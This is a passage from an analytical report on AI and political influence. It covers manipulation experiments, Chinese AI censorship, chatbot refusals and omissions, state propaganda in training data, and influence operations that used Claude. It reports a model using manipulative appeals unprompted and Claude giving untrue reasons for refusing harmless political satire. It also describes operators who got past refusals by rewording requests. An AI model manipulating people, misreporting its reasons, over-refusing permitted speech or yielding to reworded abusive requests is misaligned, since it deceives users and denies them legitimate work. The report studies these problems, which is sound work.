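Google DeepMind's 2026 experiments on more than 10,000 people did measure human reactions, but the model was given instructions rather than special training. Akbulut and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro, which Google has since replaced. For finance, participants divided an imaginary $1,000, or the equivalent in local currency, between a steady fund and a risky one. For health, they compared two invented food supplements. For public policy, they considered a proposal such as ending federal funding for public broadcasters.

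About a third of the participants talked to a version told to manipulate, a third to one with only a hidden goal, and the rest read information cards slanted towards one side. Among people who began on the other side, these percentages switched:

| Topic | Slanted cards | Model with a hidden goal | Model told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
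| Health | 46% | 41% | 55% |

On finance and public policy, talking to the model changed more minds than reading the cards did, but telling the model to manipulate people added little. On health, the model did better than the cards only when the researchers told it to manipulate people. Fewer people acted on their new views. About 15% gave up some of their bonus for a political cause after talking to either version of the model, compared with 12% after reading the cards.

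Gemini sometimes used manipulative techniques without being told to. In the conversations about public policy, a second model was used to label techniques such as appeals to fear or guilt. It flagged them in 30% of replies when Gemini was told to manipulate, and in 9% when Gemini was given only a hidden goal. These counts are rough, because the second model's labels matched those of human raters only 57% of the time on a set of difficult cases. Conversations with appeals to fear or guilt were less likely to change people's minds, while those that disparaged other groups or cast doubt on institutions and other sources were more likely to. The techniques weren't assigned at random, so these patterns don't establish which ones work.

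King (2026), in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, warns that the results don't necessarily predict what happens outside the laboratory. She also describes a new "critical capability level" in DeepMind's safety framework, a threshold for models that someone could misuse to systematically change beliefs and behaviour and cause severe harm. DeepMind calls the threshold exploratory.

The EU AI Act's ban on harmful manipulation, which has applied since February 2025, also covers subliminal techniques and exploiting vulnerabilities such as age or disability. Steering someone towards a sponsored e-book would probably fall well short of the significant harm the ban requires. However, Akbulut and colleagues point out that small harms to individuals can add up to a large harm to society.

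## How Chinese platforms use AI to remove posts

A censor doesn't have to convince anyone, so censorship depends mainly on the first two steps of the argument, that the model learns the unwritten rules and that those rules change slowly enough to be useful.

In December 2026 Zhuang Rongwen, who heads China's internet regulator, wrote that campaigns between 2021 and 2025 had removed 828 million items and taken action against 170 million accounts (translated in Cowhig, 2026). Political posts are only part of this total. For example, a campaign described in Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026) also targeted vulgar material and accounts that impersonated real people.

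Ryan, Allen and colleagues (2025) drew on company documents, procurement notices and 100 job advertisements to study how the platforms find such posts. They wrote *The party's AI* for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank, with funding from the Human Rights Foundation. They found that AI now does much of the moderation and can delete a post within seconds, but companies still hire people to make the harder decisions. By "AI" they mean older programs for sorting text and images as well as language models, and it is often unclear which a platform uses for a given task.

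### Why companies do the censoring

Chinese law holds platforms responsible for what their users post. Lawyers call this intermediary liability, and Chinese officials call it "self-discipline". *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites the Cybersecurity Law of 2017 and a set of rules from 2020, which require platforms to filter content and penalise those that don't. A law on ethnic unity that took effect in mid-2026 also requires platforms to delete and report banned content, according to *AI and The Ethnic Unity Law* (Lopez and Ottinger, 2026). *China drafts cyberbullying rules that reach AI-generated abuse* (Stan, 2026) reports that the draft rules would require platforms to expand their detection and record-keeping.

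This arrangement saves the government from having to read everything itself. Officials decide what is off limits, and companies pay to find it. A company that misses a forbidden post risks punishment, whereas a user whose harmless post disappears has no formal way to appeal. Suppose that a post has a probability p of being forbidden, that missing a forbidden post costs the company M, and that deleting a harmless one costs it W. Deleting the post is the cheaper choice on average if:

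p × M > (1 − p) × W, which means p > W / (M + W)

If missing a forbidden post harms a company 99 times as much as wrongly deleting an allowed one, the company should delete any post with more than a 1% chance of being forbidden. *Leaked files reveal China is using AI to erase history* (Xiao, 2025) quotes an internal memo that recommends a similar policy: "Delete first. Review later."

Small companies have the same duties but can't easily build their own filters, so large companies sell them the tools. Tencent, which owns the messaging app WeChat, uses a system called Tianyu to scan text, images, audio and video on its own services, and sells it to other companies. It also has a product that checks nicknames, group chats and announcements in workplace software. The search company Baidu sells a Content Censoring Platform that screens posts automatically and a Human–Machine Review Platform that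 sends doubtful ones to human reviewers. Customers can use Baidu's tools over the internet or install them on their own servers, which suits government bodies that have to keep data in China.

Much of what Ryan and colleagues report about these products comes from the companies selling them and doesn't include error rates. But the market is well documented, and it gives some of China's most capable AI companies a reason to make censorship cheaper.

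### One post's route through the system

A 2022 training manual for censors at Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, gives "one banana and four apples in a line" as something an algorithm could flag. The arrangement resembles the famous picture of a man blocking a line of tanks in Beijing in 1989, after the army had killed protesters around Tiananmen Square. Xiao obtained the manual with other leaked documents.

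Platforms combine their tools in different ways. Using the six methods that Ryan and colleagues describe, one might handle the photograph like this:

1. A keyword filter compares the caption, and any writing in the picture, with lists of banned words. "Fruit for the week" passes.
2. A classifier, a program that has learned from labelled examples, estimates how likely the picture is to be forbidden. If the score is high, the platform blocks the post.
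3. If the score is middling, ranking controls keep the post out of most people's feeds. The person who uploaded it can still see it and may not notice that hardly anyone else can.
4. Staff watch a monitoring dashboard for sudden rises in sensitive topics. If hundreds of people start posting fruit, the staff may spot the trend even if the classifier missed the individual pictures.
5. The platform raises the user's risk score. After repeated violations it may limit how often they can post, or close the account.
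6. Human reviewers decide doubtful cases. According to the leaked documents, a video that becomes popular or matches a sensitive pattern may go through four levels of human checks.

Platforms also remove private messages. In September 2025, a live microphone picked up Xi Jinping talking to Vladimir Putin about people living to 150. *China's AI-Empowered Censorship* (Nathan Law, 2026) describes a WeChat user who sent a colleague a joke about "immortality". The message stayed on the user's computer but vanished from their phone, and the colleague never received it. Removing messages silently gives people less to complain about and makes it harder for anyone inventing coded language to find out whether it gets past the censors.

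### What a language model adds to a list of banned words

A keyword filter blocks messages that contain certain words, regardless of what the sender is saying about the subject. Early in the coronavirus outbreak, WeChat blocked at least 516 keyword combinations, censoring neutral messages about the epidemic as well as critical ones, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

The filter also misses criticism that uses only ordinary words. The Chinese proverb "When the tree falls, the monkeys scatter" means that followers desert a leader who loses power. People can say it about a bankrupt company or a football manager. But someone who posts it on the evening the Communist Party dismisses a senior official is probably making a political point. A keyword filter has to block the proverb everywhere or allow it everywhere, unless someone writes a rule for that evening.

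A language model can read the proverb together with the news story it responds to. Staff can also tell the model in plain language what to flag, such as any suggestion that a leader is losing control, and change that instruction in minutes. With an older classifier, they would usually have to collect and label new examples and retrain it.

The proverb appears in a dataset that TechCrunch reported on in March 2025. Marc Hofer, who writes the NetAskari newsletter, had found the dataset on an unsecured server. It contains about 133,000 items and takes up 300 gigabytes, according to Global Voices. The China Media Project (2025) analysed a small part of it and found that each article came with the same instruction for a language model to act as a data annotator for "public sentiment management" and put the article into one of 38 categories. Some categories, such as culture and sports, were harmless.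 The three with the highest priority covered military matters, social developments and current affairs, with Taiwan's political situation given as an example of current affairs.

The server had links to Baidu, but nobody has confirmed who compiled the dataset or how they used it. The model's instruction was to sort articles by subject for "public opinion monitoring", an industry that tracks online discussion for governments and companies. It didn't include deleting any articles. The results might have gone to censors, analysts writing reports or engineers training another model. The dataset is therefore good evidence that someone was preparing language models to sort Chinese political writing in bulk, but weak evidence that the models removed any of it. The proverb's presence in the dataset also doesn't show that a model understood the hint.

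Xiao Qiang, who studies Chinese censorship at the University of California, Berkeley, told reporters that a model trained on such instructions would make state control of information more efficient and fine-grained. The tests of coded language and irony earlier in this report support his prediction, since the better models often work out a meaning that no keyword reveals.

### How many harmless posts a filter removes

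As with the coded restaurant reviews, most of what a filter flags can be harmless when forbidden posts are rare, and on a large platform the mistakes add up quickly. Imagine a platform that receives 100 million posts a day, of which one in 1,000 breaks the rules. Its filter catches 90% of the forbidden posts and wrongly flags 1% of the others. If the platform deletes everything the filter flags, the daily result is:

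- forbidden posts removed: 100,000 × 90% = 90,000
- harmless posts removed: 99,900,000 × 1% = 999,000

The filter classifies about 99% of posts correctly, but more than 90% of the posts it deletes are lawful. It would remove about 365 million lawful posts a year, or 1 million a day. Reducing the error rate to 0.1% would cut the daily number to 99,900, still more than the number of forbidden posts it catches.

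The same filter would be very useful if people checked its work. The leaked documents show that some reviewers must check hundreds of posts an hour. At 300 an hour, a reviewer could check 2,400 posts in an eight-hour day, spending 12 seconds on each. The platform would need about 450 reviewers on duty to check every post the filter flagged, compared with about 42,000 to check every post. Job advertisements most commonly offered 3,000 to 6,000 yuan a month, or about $420 to $840, so 450 reviewers would cost roughly $190,000 to $380,000 a month. A large platform could easily afford that, but it would save the money by deleting flagged posts before anyone checked them, and the law gives it little reason to worry about deleting harmless ones.

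These figures are invented, because the platforms reveal very little about how they moderate. If 1% of the 828 million items removed in the official campaigns were harmless, more than 8 million removals would be mistakes.

Human Rights in China, a campaign group, collected several apparent censorship mistakes in July 2026 (HRIC, 2026). Tencent's QQ Space seems to have blocked a video by the Communist Youth League celebrating the Party's 105th anniversary. A blogger on WeChat complained that the platform had flagged harmless comments from readers. When England beat France 6–4 in a World Cup match, the score matched a common way of referring to 4 June, the date of the Tiananmen massacre. A state broadcaster's video about the match on Douyin got 197,000 likes but showed only 80 comments, which suggests that the platform was holding back comments from football fans.

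### What people still have to judge

Ryan and colleagues found that employers wanted reviewers who had "political acumen" and a feel for the news, and who could recognise satire, coded speech and shifts in what the Party tolerates. Most of the jobs were entry-level roles for graduates. Reviewers also help train the software by reporting new slang and posts that it missed or wrongly flagged.

ChinaFile's *‘Survival Comes First’* (2025) estimates that tens of thousands of people do this work and that the number is growing, while Xiao reports hundreds of thousands.

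Companies still employ these reviewers partly because some models miss hints and codes that a native speaker would catch. Better models should make fewer such mistakes, and Ryan and colleagues expect companies to need fewer reviewers as AI improves.

A shortage of examples may hold back AI censorship. Law, a former Hong Kong legislator now active in the democracy movement, describes what scholars call the authoritarian data problem. The more a state frightens people out of criticising it, the less criticism its software has to learn from, even if platforms keep copies of the posts they delete.

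Censors can look abroad for examples. Yang argues in *The Authoritarian Data Problem* that data from democracies is valuable to AI used for repression. Nathan Law doubts that it can make up for a shortage of examples from China, because people on foreign platforms write about Chinese politics differently from people inside the country. That shortage may matter less for language models than for older classifiers. In the study of extremist slang, ten example posts were often enough for a model to work out what a word meant.

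Models face a different limit in political censorship, because the rule may not exist yet. A model can learn that mentioning an early start is a way to ask guests to leave, because millions of people follow that convention and write about it. But a censor has to know what an official will object to, and the official may not have decided. The leaked documents describe no permanent rule book, and the government's instructions can change daily. China Digital Times' *Cyberspace Administration of China* lists 718 leaked directives to one video platform, LeTV, between March 2017 and March 2020, an average of four or five a week.

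However good its language skills, a model can't know what an order will say before it is written, and neither can a person. Liu Lipeng, who used to moderate posts for the social media platform Weibo, told Xiao that censors who didn't understand a post would send it to a group chat for discussion. An experienced censor can make a good guess based on the news and on what has angered officials before, and a model with the same information might learn to do so too. Once an order arrives, a model can apply it across the whole platform much faster than people can. Human judgement is therefore likely to matter longest in the hours between an unexpected event and the first instructions about it.

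There is little public evidence from 2026 on whether newer models have reduced the need for reviewers. Xinhua reported in September that Beijing's authorities had told platforms to upgrade their systems to catch new variants of banned material, and that the largest platforms had expanded their databases of known violations. It gave no accuracy figures, and a database of known violations is little help against a new code. In March, Nathan Law wrote that people still made the final decision in ambiguous cases. But models have improved a great deal since Ryan and colleagues did their research, and companies could have handed much more of the work to them without outsiders knowing.

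### Uyghur, Tibetan, Mongolian and Korean

The filters are weaker in the languages of China's ethnic minorities. Ryan and colleagues found that DeepSeek and other large commercial models handled these languages poorly, which they attribute to the small market. Of China's 1.4 billion people, about 12 million are Uyghur, roughly 6 million each are Tibetan and Mongolian, and fewer than 2 million are ethnic Korean. Many people in these groups don't read their group's language, partly because the government has cut back teaching in it. A company that paid for a good Tibetan model would therefore have few customers. This explanation is less convincing for Korean, since South Korea provides a large market and plenty of text to train on.

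Platforms have dealt with the gap partly by hiring reviewers who know Uyghur or Tibetan. The state is also paying for models that companies have had little reason to build. In 2023 the education ministry set up a laboratory at Minzu University of China in Beijing that develops models in all four languages. Its researchers collect the text, pictures, emoticons and videos people post. They want to build a "public-opinion prevention and control platform" that would follow topics, measure how people feel about them and warn the authorities. They also plan to monitor countries in the Belt and Road Initiative, China's overseas infrastructure programme, some of which have speakers of the same languages.

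Other projects have more ordinary aims. According to Tibetan Review, the developers of the Tibetan model SunshineGLM V1.0 suggest using it for farming, tourism, education and health care. But a model that can answer a farmer's questions in Tibetan could also help sort Tibetan posts. The evidence on surveillance consists mostly of research plans and official statements. It shows what the state wants and that it has begun testing some systems, but not how many posts those systems have flagged.

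In November 2026, Lopez and Ottinger reported that AI was still worse at policing minority languages than many people assume. The state had made progress in collecting data and building models, but this progress had not reached commercial models. The ones Lopez and Ottinger tested still wrote hate speech in Kazakh and Mongolian when asked. This is only indirect evidence about filters, because refusing to write hate speech is a different task from detecting it in someone else's post. Still, the law on ethnic unity already applies to posts that the software can't reliably read, and a platform that fears punishment may find it safer to restrict a whole language.

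## What chatbots refuse, omit or repeat about governments

A platform can delete a post only after somebody has written it, but a chatbot writes its own answers, so whoever controls it can leave information out from the start. Hard censorship, where the chatbot refuses to answer, is easy to notice. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (Noels, Bied and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek apologised and said it couldn't answer when researchers asked about Liu Xiaobo, a Nobel Peace Prize winner whom China imprisoned. Soft censorship, where the chatbot answers but omits information, is harder to notice. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) describes a Chinese model that discussed internet censorship in China without mentioning the Great Firewall, the system that blocks foreign websites. The model said the government manages the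 internet lawfully to keep it clean and protect people's rights.

Researchers can count refusals fairly easily, but to count omissions they first have to decide what a complete answer would contain. Noels and colleagues collected descriptions of 2,371 political figures from 14 models. If at least 80% of the models mentioned something, such as a war crime, the researchers counted its absence from another description as soft censorship. By this measure, Baidu's chatbot Wenxiaoyan rarely refused to discuss Chinese figures but often left out what other models mentioned. The method is weakest for Chinese figures, where it would be most useful, because the models reached an 80% consensus on crimes for only 9 of the 57 born in China. Some of the apparent omissions may also be disagreements, since most of the models were Western, or may result from Wenxiaoyan's shorter-than-average answers.

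### The same questions for Chinese and foreign models

Since August 2023, Chinese rules have required public chatbots to uphold "core socialist values", and companies have to pass a security assessment before releasing one. To see whether Chinese models behave differently, Pan and Xu asked four Chinese and five American models 145 questions about Chinese politics. They took the subjects from events censored on Chinese social media, reports by Human Rights Watch, and Wikipedia pages that China had blocked individually. They generally asked each model every question in 100 separate conversations.

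When the questions were in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of them, DeepSeek about 36%, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. None of the American models refused more than 3%. The Chinese models' answers were also shorter, even after the researchers removed the refusals.

About 22% of DeepSeek's responses were completely inaccurate, compared with 6–10% for the American models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons. Wrong answers are weaker evidence of censorship than refusals, because a model trained on little text about a dissident may give a false answer for lack of information. Censorship may, however, be the reason the training data contained so little about that person.

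The Chinese models might also have refused more for reasons unrelated to the rules, such as different training text or lower capability. To check this, Pan and Xu asked the questions in English, and the refusal rates fell, but by much less than the gap between Chinese and American models. They also looked separately at 30 less sensitive questions, on subjects people in China can discuss openly. The Chinese models refused far fewer of these, which wouldn't happen if they were just bad at answering questions about China.

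These checks make regulation the most likely main cause, though the study is observational and can't prove it. ChatGLM, which refused least, was the only Chinese model released before the rules took effect. This is consistent with regulation being the cause, but ChatGLM is only one model, and it came out of a university. All nine models in the study are now obsolete.

This kind of censorship can affect people who aren't asking about politics. DeepSeek refused to give Pan and Xu travel advice about a section of the Great Wall, possibly because an inscription nearby praises Mao Zedong.

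### Where in the exchange the block occurs

A refusal can come from the model or from a separate filter that the company has put around it. Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues, in *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services* (2026), looked for such filters in five Chinese chatbot services. In March 2025 they asked each service 80 sensitive questions in English and in both forms of written Chinese, five times each, and recorded the data passing between the service and the browser. This let them see text that the service had sent but the user never got to read. They found blocks at three stages:

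1. **Input.** The service rejects the question before the model starts to answer.
2. **Search.** The service looks for web pages to base the answer on, then stops. In some cases it has already sent the links to the user's computer.
3. **Output.** The model writes an answer, and the service cuts it off or replaces it when forbidden material appears.

When a user asked Alibaba's Qwen who the leader of China was, the model generated the correct answer, Xi Jinping. An output block hid the answer, and the user saw only a warning about inappropriate content.

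| Service | Questions blocked at least once, out of 240 | Most common stage |
|---|---|---|
| Baidu-Chat | 186 | Output |
| Kimi | 117 | Output |
| DeepSeek | 88 | Output |
| Qwen | 62 | Input |
| Doubao | 14 | Input |

Doubao appears to be by far the least censored, but the study left out refusals that a model writes itself. ByteDance, which owns Doubao, may have trained its model to avoid sensitive answers, leaving the filter little to block.

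Input blocks were very consistent, since the filter reads the same question each time. Output blocks were less consistent because a model words its answer differently each time and may or may not mention the forbidden subject. Of 349 cases in which a service blocked its own answer to a question at least once, only 29 involved a block on all five attempts.

Four of the services refused at the input stage to explain in Chinese what "May 35th" means. People invented the term as a code for 4 June, the date of the Tiananmen massacre, because censors were looking for the real date. A simple filter is enough to block a code this well known.

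Ablove and colleagues argue that companies need these filters because training alone can't guarantee that a model will obey the law. The filters are part of the service, so they don't apply when people download an open version of the model and run it themselves, though the model still leaves out whatever it has learned to omit.

### How state media gets into Western models

OpenAI and Anthropic don't have to follow Chinese rules on chatbots, but they train their models on text from the web, and the Chinese state strongly influences what appears there in Chinese. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, May 2026) uses six studies to trace how that influence could affect the answers people get.

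**State media in training data.** The researchers compared two collections of state news with the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public collection of web pages for training language models. One contained 530,694 newspaper articles based on scripts from the central government, and the other contained 198,872 articles from an app that teaches Xi Jinping's ideas. About 3.1 million of these web pages, or 1.64%, shared long runs of wording with the state's articles. Among pages that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share was as high as 24%.

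According to the researchers, this is 41 times the number of pages from Chinese Wikipedia. The comparison is a little uneven because it counts copies of state articles anywhere on the web but only Wikipedia's own pages. When the researchers looked for copied text from both sources, the ratio was 12 to 1. Only 12% of the matching pages came from a known government or news site, so a company that removed those sites from its training data would keep most of the propaganda.

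**Memorised phrases.** OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish their training data, so the researchers tested whether the companies' models could reproduce parts of it. They gave each model the first ten words of 20-word phrases typical of state media. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases nearly word for word, at least as often as they completed common phrases from the rest of the Chinese web. The state media phrases were therefore probably in the training data.

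**Retraining Llama 2.** The third study is the only one that changed a model's training text and measured the effect. The researchers took Llama 2 13B, an old model trained on very little Chinese, and trained each of several copies further on one of three kinds of text: scripted news, other news from state-controlled newspapers on similar subjects, or ordinary Chinese web pages. They then asked each copy 144 political questions in Chinese and used GPT-4o to judge whether the copy's answer or the original model's was more favourable to the Chinese government.

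After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the retrained model gave the more favourable answer almost 80% of the time, where 50% would mean no change. The other two kinds of text raised the score by less. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered yes. After 64,000 scripted articles, the retrained model answered that China is a democracy, while the copy trained on ordinary web pages still answered that it is an autocracy.

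This is good causal evidence that scripted news can change a model's answers, and that it changes them more than other Chinese text does. It is weaker evidence of how large the effect is in ChatGPT. The 80% is how often the answer became more favourable, and some of those changes could be very small. The researchers also added the articles at the end of training, when new text tends to have more influence, and used a model trained on hardly any other Chinese text that could dilute their effect.

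**The same questions in Chinese and English.** In the retraining experiment, the effect was strongest in Chinese and in languages that share its characters. If commercial models have also learned from state media, their answers should be more favourable to Beijing in Chinese than in English. The researchers put the same questions to GPT-3.5 in both languages and translated the answers so that nine research assistants could compare them without knowing the original language of each. The assistants chose the answer originally written in Chinese as more favourable to China 75% of the time. On questions unrelated to China, they chose it 53% of the time, which is close to chance.

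The fifth study repeated the comparison, with the same result, using questions about Xi or the Communist Party that people had typed into ChatGPT or posted on Chinese question-and-answer sites.

These two comparisons show that changing the language changes the answer, but not why. Propaganda is one possible reason, though censorship of critical posts or sincere patriotism among people who write in Chinese would have a similar effect.

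Finally, the researchers looked for the pattern elsewhere, in 37 countries. They chose countries that are home to at least 70% of the speakers of their national language, such as Vietnam, Poland and Turkmenistan, because a government has less influence over a language that people mostly speak abroad. They asked four models about each country in its own language and in English. The less free a country's press, the more the answers in its own language tended to favour its government, compared with those in English. This is a correlation, and countries without a free press differ from the others in many ways. A free press also publishes a lot of bad news about governments, which would produce part of the pattern without any propaganda.

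The commercial models in these studies dated from 2023 and 2024. Waight and colleagues have since repeated the memory test, the language comparison and the international audit with newer ones. The newer models completed far more of the state-media phrases, as expected of larger models. Despite two years of work on safety, all of them were still more favourable to China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English, and across 38 countries the correlation between press freedom and favourable answers was −0.89. The repeat didn't include the retraining experiment, so the causal evidence still comes from small, old models.

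### One language, two scripts

*An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* (Ahmed, Knockel and Greenstadt, 2025) tested seven Western models by comparing Simplified and Traditional Chinese, which differ from each other much less than Chinese and English do. People in mainland China write in Simplified characters, while people in Taiwan and Hong Kong mostly use Traditional ones. A sentence can have the same words in the same order in both scripts, but a model receives different symbols.

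When asked about the Uyghurs in Traditional Chinese characters, ChatGPT described surveillance, camps and genocide. When asked in Simplified characters, it described farming, music and festivals, and ended with a sentence about "some tense relations" with Han people. This could have happened without anyone at OpenAI intending it, since the model may just have followed how people usually write about Uyghurs in each script.

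Ahmed and colleagues report evidence of bias in all seven models, though each model showed a difference between Simplified and Traditional characters on only three to six of the eight measures. One measure counted a difference in refusals in either direction, and most of the models refused more often in Traditional characters, which is not what you would expect if they were imitating mainland censorship. The measures of opinion are more convincing, because answers in Simplified characters were generally more neutral.

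Training data probably influences chatbots' answers less than control of the company does, at least for China. When Waight and colleagues compared DeepSeek-R1 with GPT-4o, DeepSeek's answer was more favourable to China for 99% of the questions, in English as well as Chinese.

### Flyers against kings and presidents

Western models also refuse some requests to criticise governments. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) tested this with ten models in March 2026. The Board is an independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions, and one of the models was Meta's. The Board chose five countries that punish people for criticising the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five places that don't (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States).

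The Board asked each model in English for a protest flyer and a satirical limerick about leaders and institutions in each place. On average the models refused 34% of these requests for the restrictive countries and 14% for the freer ones. The averages hide enormous differences, as these eight models show:

| Model | Refusals, freer places | Refusals, restrictive countries |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16% | 59% |
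| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 7% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

For the restrictive countries, Google's Gemini 3 Pro refused 30% of the requests and its Gemini 3 Flash refused none, so developers clearly do not have to accept refusals. Newer versions have since replaced most of these models.

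Some of the explanations for the refusals were untrue. Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined to make a flyer about the Saudi crown prince on the grounds that it couldn't make one about any political leader, but it made all five flyers the Board requested about Donald Trump and all five about King Charles. Gemini 3 Pro cited Thailand's law against insulting the king, though the request came from Australia, where that law doesn't apply.

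A developer who trains a model to avoid getting people hurt might produce some of these refusals without thinking about censorship, so they don't necessarily show that the models have absorbed the censors' rules. The request for a flyer began by saying that there was a protest in the country, and a person who hands out such a flyer in Bangkok could go to prison. Most models refused flyers more often than limericks, which fits this explanation.

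The models' opinions also don't seem to show loyalty to restrictive governments. When the Board asked whether people should support a government, the models that answered were more likely to answer yes for freer places. They were less likely to recommend joining a protest in restrictive countries, but often because of the danger rather than approval of the government.

Taiwan doesn't fit the theory about laws. It has strong protections for free speech, yet Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 47.5% of the requests about it, compared with 7.5% for the other four free places. Perhaps the model treats anything close to the dispute with China as sensitive. The Board says it can't determine the cause of any of these patterns. One exception also matters more because the Board tested only ten places, which it picked by hand.

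None of this research shows that Beijing has deliberately manipulated Western models. Its propaganda was written for Chinese readers, much of it before chatbots were popular. Waight and colleagues believe that the influence so far has been "indirect and unintentional", but they worry that governments now have a reason to publish text aimed at models. State media is well placed to influence models because it is free to read, while many independent newspapers charge readers or are fighting AI companies in court.

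### Stories planted for a search to find

Getting a claim into a model's training data takes months, and the claim then has to compete with everything else in the data. Many chatbots also search the web before they answer, so a false story can reach users within hours.

On 20 October 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, a video appeared on X that falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate, of misconduct. It was probably made with AI, and researchers linked it to Storm-1516, a Russian influence operation. More than 850,000 people viewed it in the first day, before X suspended the account. The next morning, Google's Gemini and AI Overviews and Microsoft's Copilot repeated the false claim when NewsGuard, a company that tracks online falsehoods, asked about it. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*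 adds that the pages AI Overviews cited didn't mention the matter.

Jessica Brandt, who wrote the Council's analysis, attributes this to what researchers call a data void. When a story has just broken or a subject is obscure, there may be no reliable reporting, so a search returns whatever exists. Brandt argues that a chatbot makes a rumour seem authoritative by presenting it as an answer, and so helps it reach more people than a social media post could. Her point about authority is plausible, but she is guessing about reach. The video had 850,000 views, but nobody has published how many voters asked a chatbot about it. It is also unclear whether Storm-1516 was targeting chatbots or reached them by chance.

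*Russia Is 'Grooming' Global AI Models to Cite Propaganda Sources* (Maxwell, 2025) reported in March 2025 that NewsGuard had found ten leading chatbots repeating disinformation from Russian sites. NewsGuard pointed to the Pravda network, nearly 300 sites that pose as news outlets and that, by NewsGuard's count, published 6.3 million articles in 2025. That is more than a person could read, which is one reason to suspect that the articles are intended for machines.

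NewsGuard's audits use three prompts for each false claim drawn from its database: an innocent question, a leading prompt that assumes the claim is true and asks for details, and a request from a supposed propagandist for help spreading it. *Claude's Foreign-Influence Problem* (Marchl, Chomnalez and Blachez, 2026) used this method to test the free version of Claude in April 2026, with ten claims from Russian sources and ten from Iranian ones. Claude repeated the Russian claims in 15% of its answers to the innocent and leading prompts, and the Iranian claims in 20%. In one answer, it cited a Pravda site and affirmed the claim that 450 Ukrainians die every month crossing a river to avoid the draft. Ukrainian officials had counted 70 deaths across all the country's borders in four years.

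The river example is striking, but 15% is only three answers out of 20. The true rate could be from about 5% to 36%, so the audit can't establish that Claude had got worse, as Marchl and colleagues suggest. Outsiders can't check how NewsGuard chose the claims, because the database is private. NewsGuard also sells data and safety products to AI companies, which gives it an interest in finding problems. Its leading prompts usefully measure how a chatbot responds to someone who already believes the story, but they don't measure how often ordinary users encounter falsehoods.

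In a 2025 article in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review*, Maxim Alyukov and colleagues challenged the idea of grooming. In their small test of four chatbots, about 5% of answers repeated Russian disinformation and 8% referred to Pravda sites, often with a warning that the claim was doubtful. The references tended to appear when reliable outlets hadn't covered the subject of the question. The researchers concluded that these gaps, known as data voids, were a better explanation than a successful campaign to corrupt the models.

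Two later tests fit this explanation, although their results seem to conflict. In August 2026, NPR and NewsGuard put 30 questions based on Russian, Chinese and Iranian propaganda to six chatbots and four search engines (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*). One question was why Ukraine had bombed a famous monastery in Kyiv, which Russia had in fact shelled. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) reports that the chatbots mostly debunked the falsehoods and did better than the search engines, while the AI summaries above search results did worse.

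But in October, the Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) reported that Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large each repeated false or contested claims from pro-Kremlin sites in about 70% of 128 answers. The organization had deliberately chosen subjects with little or no mainstream coverage, and "contested" claims aren't always false. By contrast, news outlets around the world report the shelling of a monastery in Kyiv, so a chatbot that searches for it finds accurate coverage.

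A chatbot is therefore most likely to repeat a planted story in the first hours after it appears, or when few journalists cover the subject. Brandt suggests that chatbots should tell users when they have found only a few weak sources, as many search engines already do. The company could do this without knowing whether the story is true, which it may not have been able to find out on the morning after the Talarico video.

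## Influence operations: what was produced, who saw it and what it changed

Companies that run chatbots sometimes catch propagandists using them to write false stories. In September 2026 Anthropic described nine influence operations that had used Claude. The operators included state media, an exiled opposition movement and private firms with paying clients. OpenAI has exposed 30 operations in two and a half years, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). These cases show a lot about what propagandists ask language models to do, but less about how many people saw the results and almost nothing about how the results affected people's beliefs.

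### Seventy newspapers from one agency

LKM Company, a digital advertising agency in France, ran about 70 websites that looked like independent local newspapers. They published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, under the names of invented journalists. Each site had a matching account on X, and more than 250 other fake accounts commented on the articles and spread them.

Claude wrote some of the articles from scratch and rewrote others from real journalism. The agency sometimes had it turn one news story into versions with opposite political slants for different audiences, or add politics to a story that had none. Anthropic concluded that the agency changed sides according to who was paying, though Anthropic couldn't confirm who the customers were. The sites published 318 articles about the Democratic Republic of Congo, most of them supporting its government. In September 2025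 they posted nearly identical articles about the country's conflict with Rwanda within three minutes of one another, each with its tone adjusted for its region.

Slanting a story for a particular readership requires a sense of how those readers expect a newspaper to sound. Models learn unwritten rules of this sort from text. Human editors can slant stories this way too, but the agency would have needed a large staff to do it in 20 languages.

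An operation aimed at Malaysia used Claude more for programming than for writing. Anthropic traced it to BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, a technology company in Istanbul that sold access to an election-manipulation platform. Claude helped build software that managed about 1,000 fake accounts on X and profiled voters in all 222 parliamentary constituencies, with a focus on race, religion and royalty. Claude also rewrote articles for a fake news site and worked on dossiers of invented allegations against an opposition politician. It refused some requests, but the operators reworded them and carried on. One request was for a million artificial views for the prime minister's account, which would make him look popular without persuading anyone directly.

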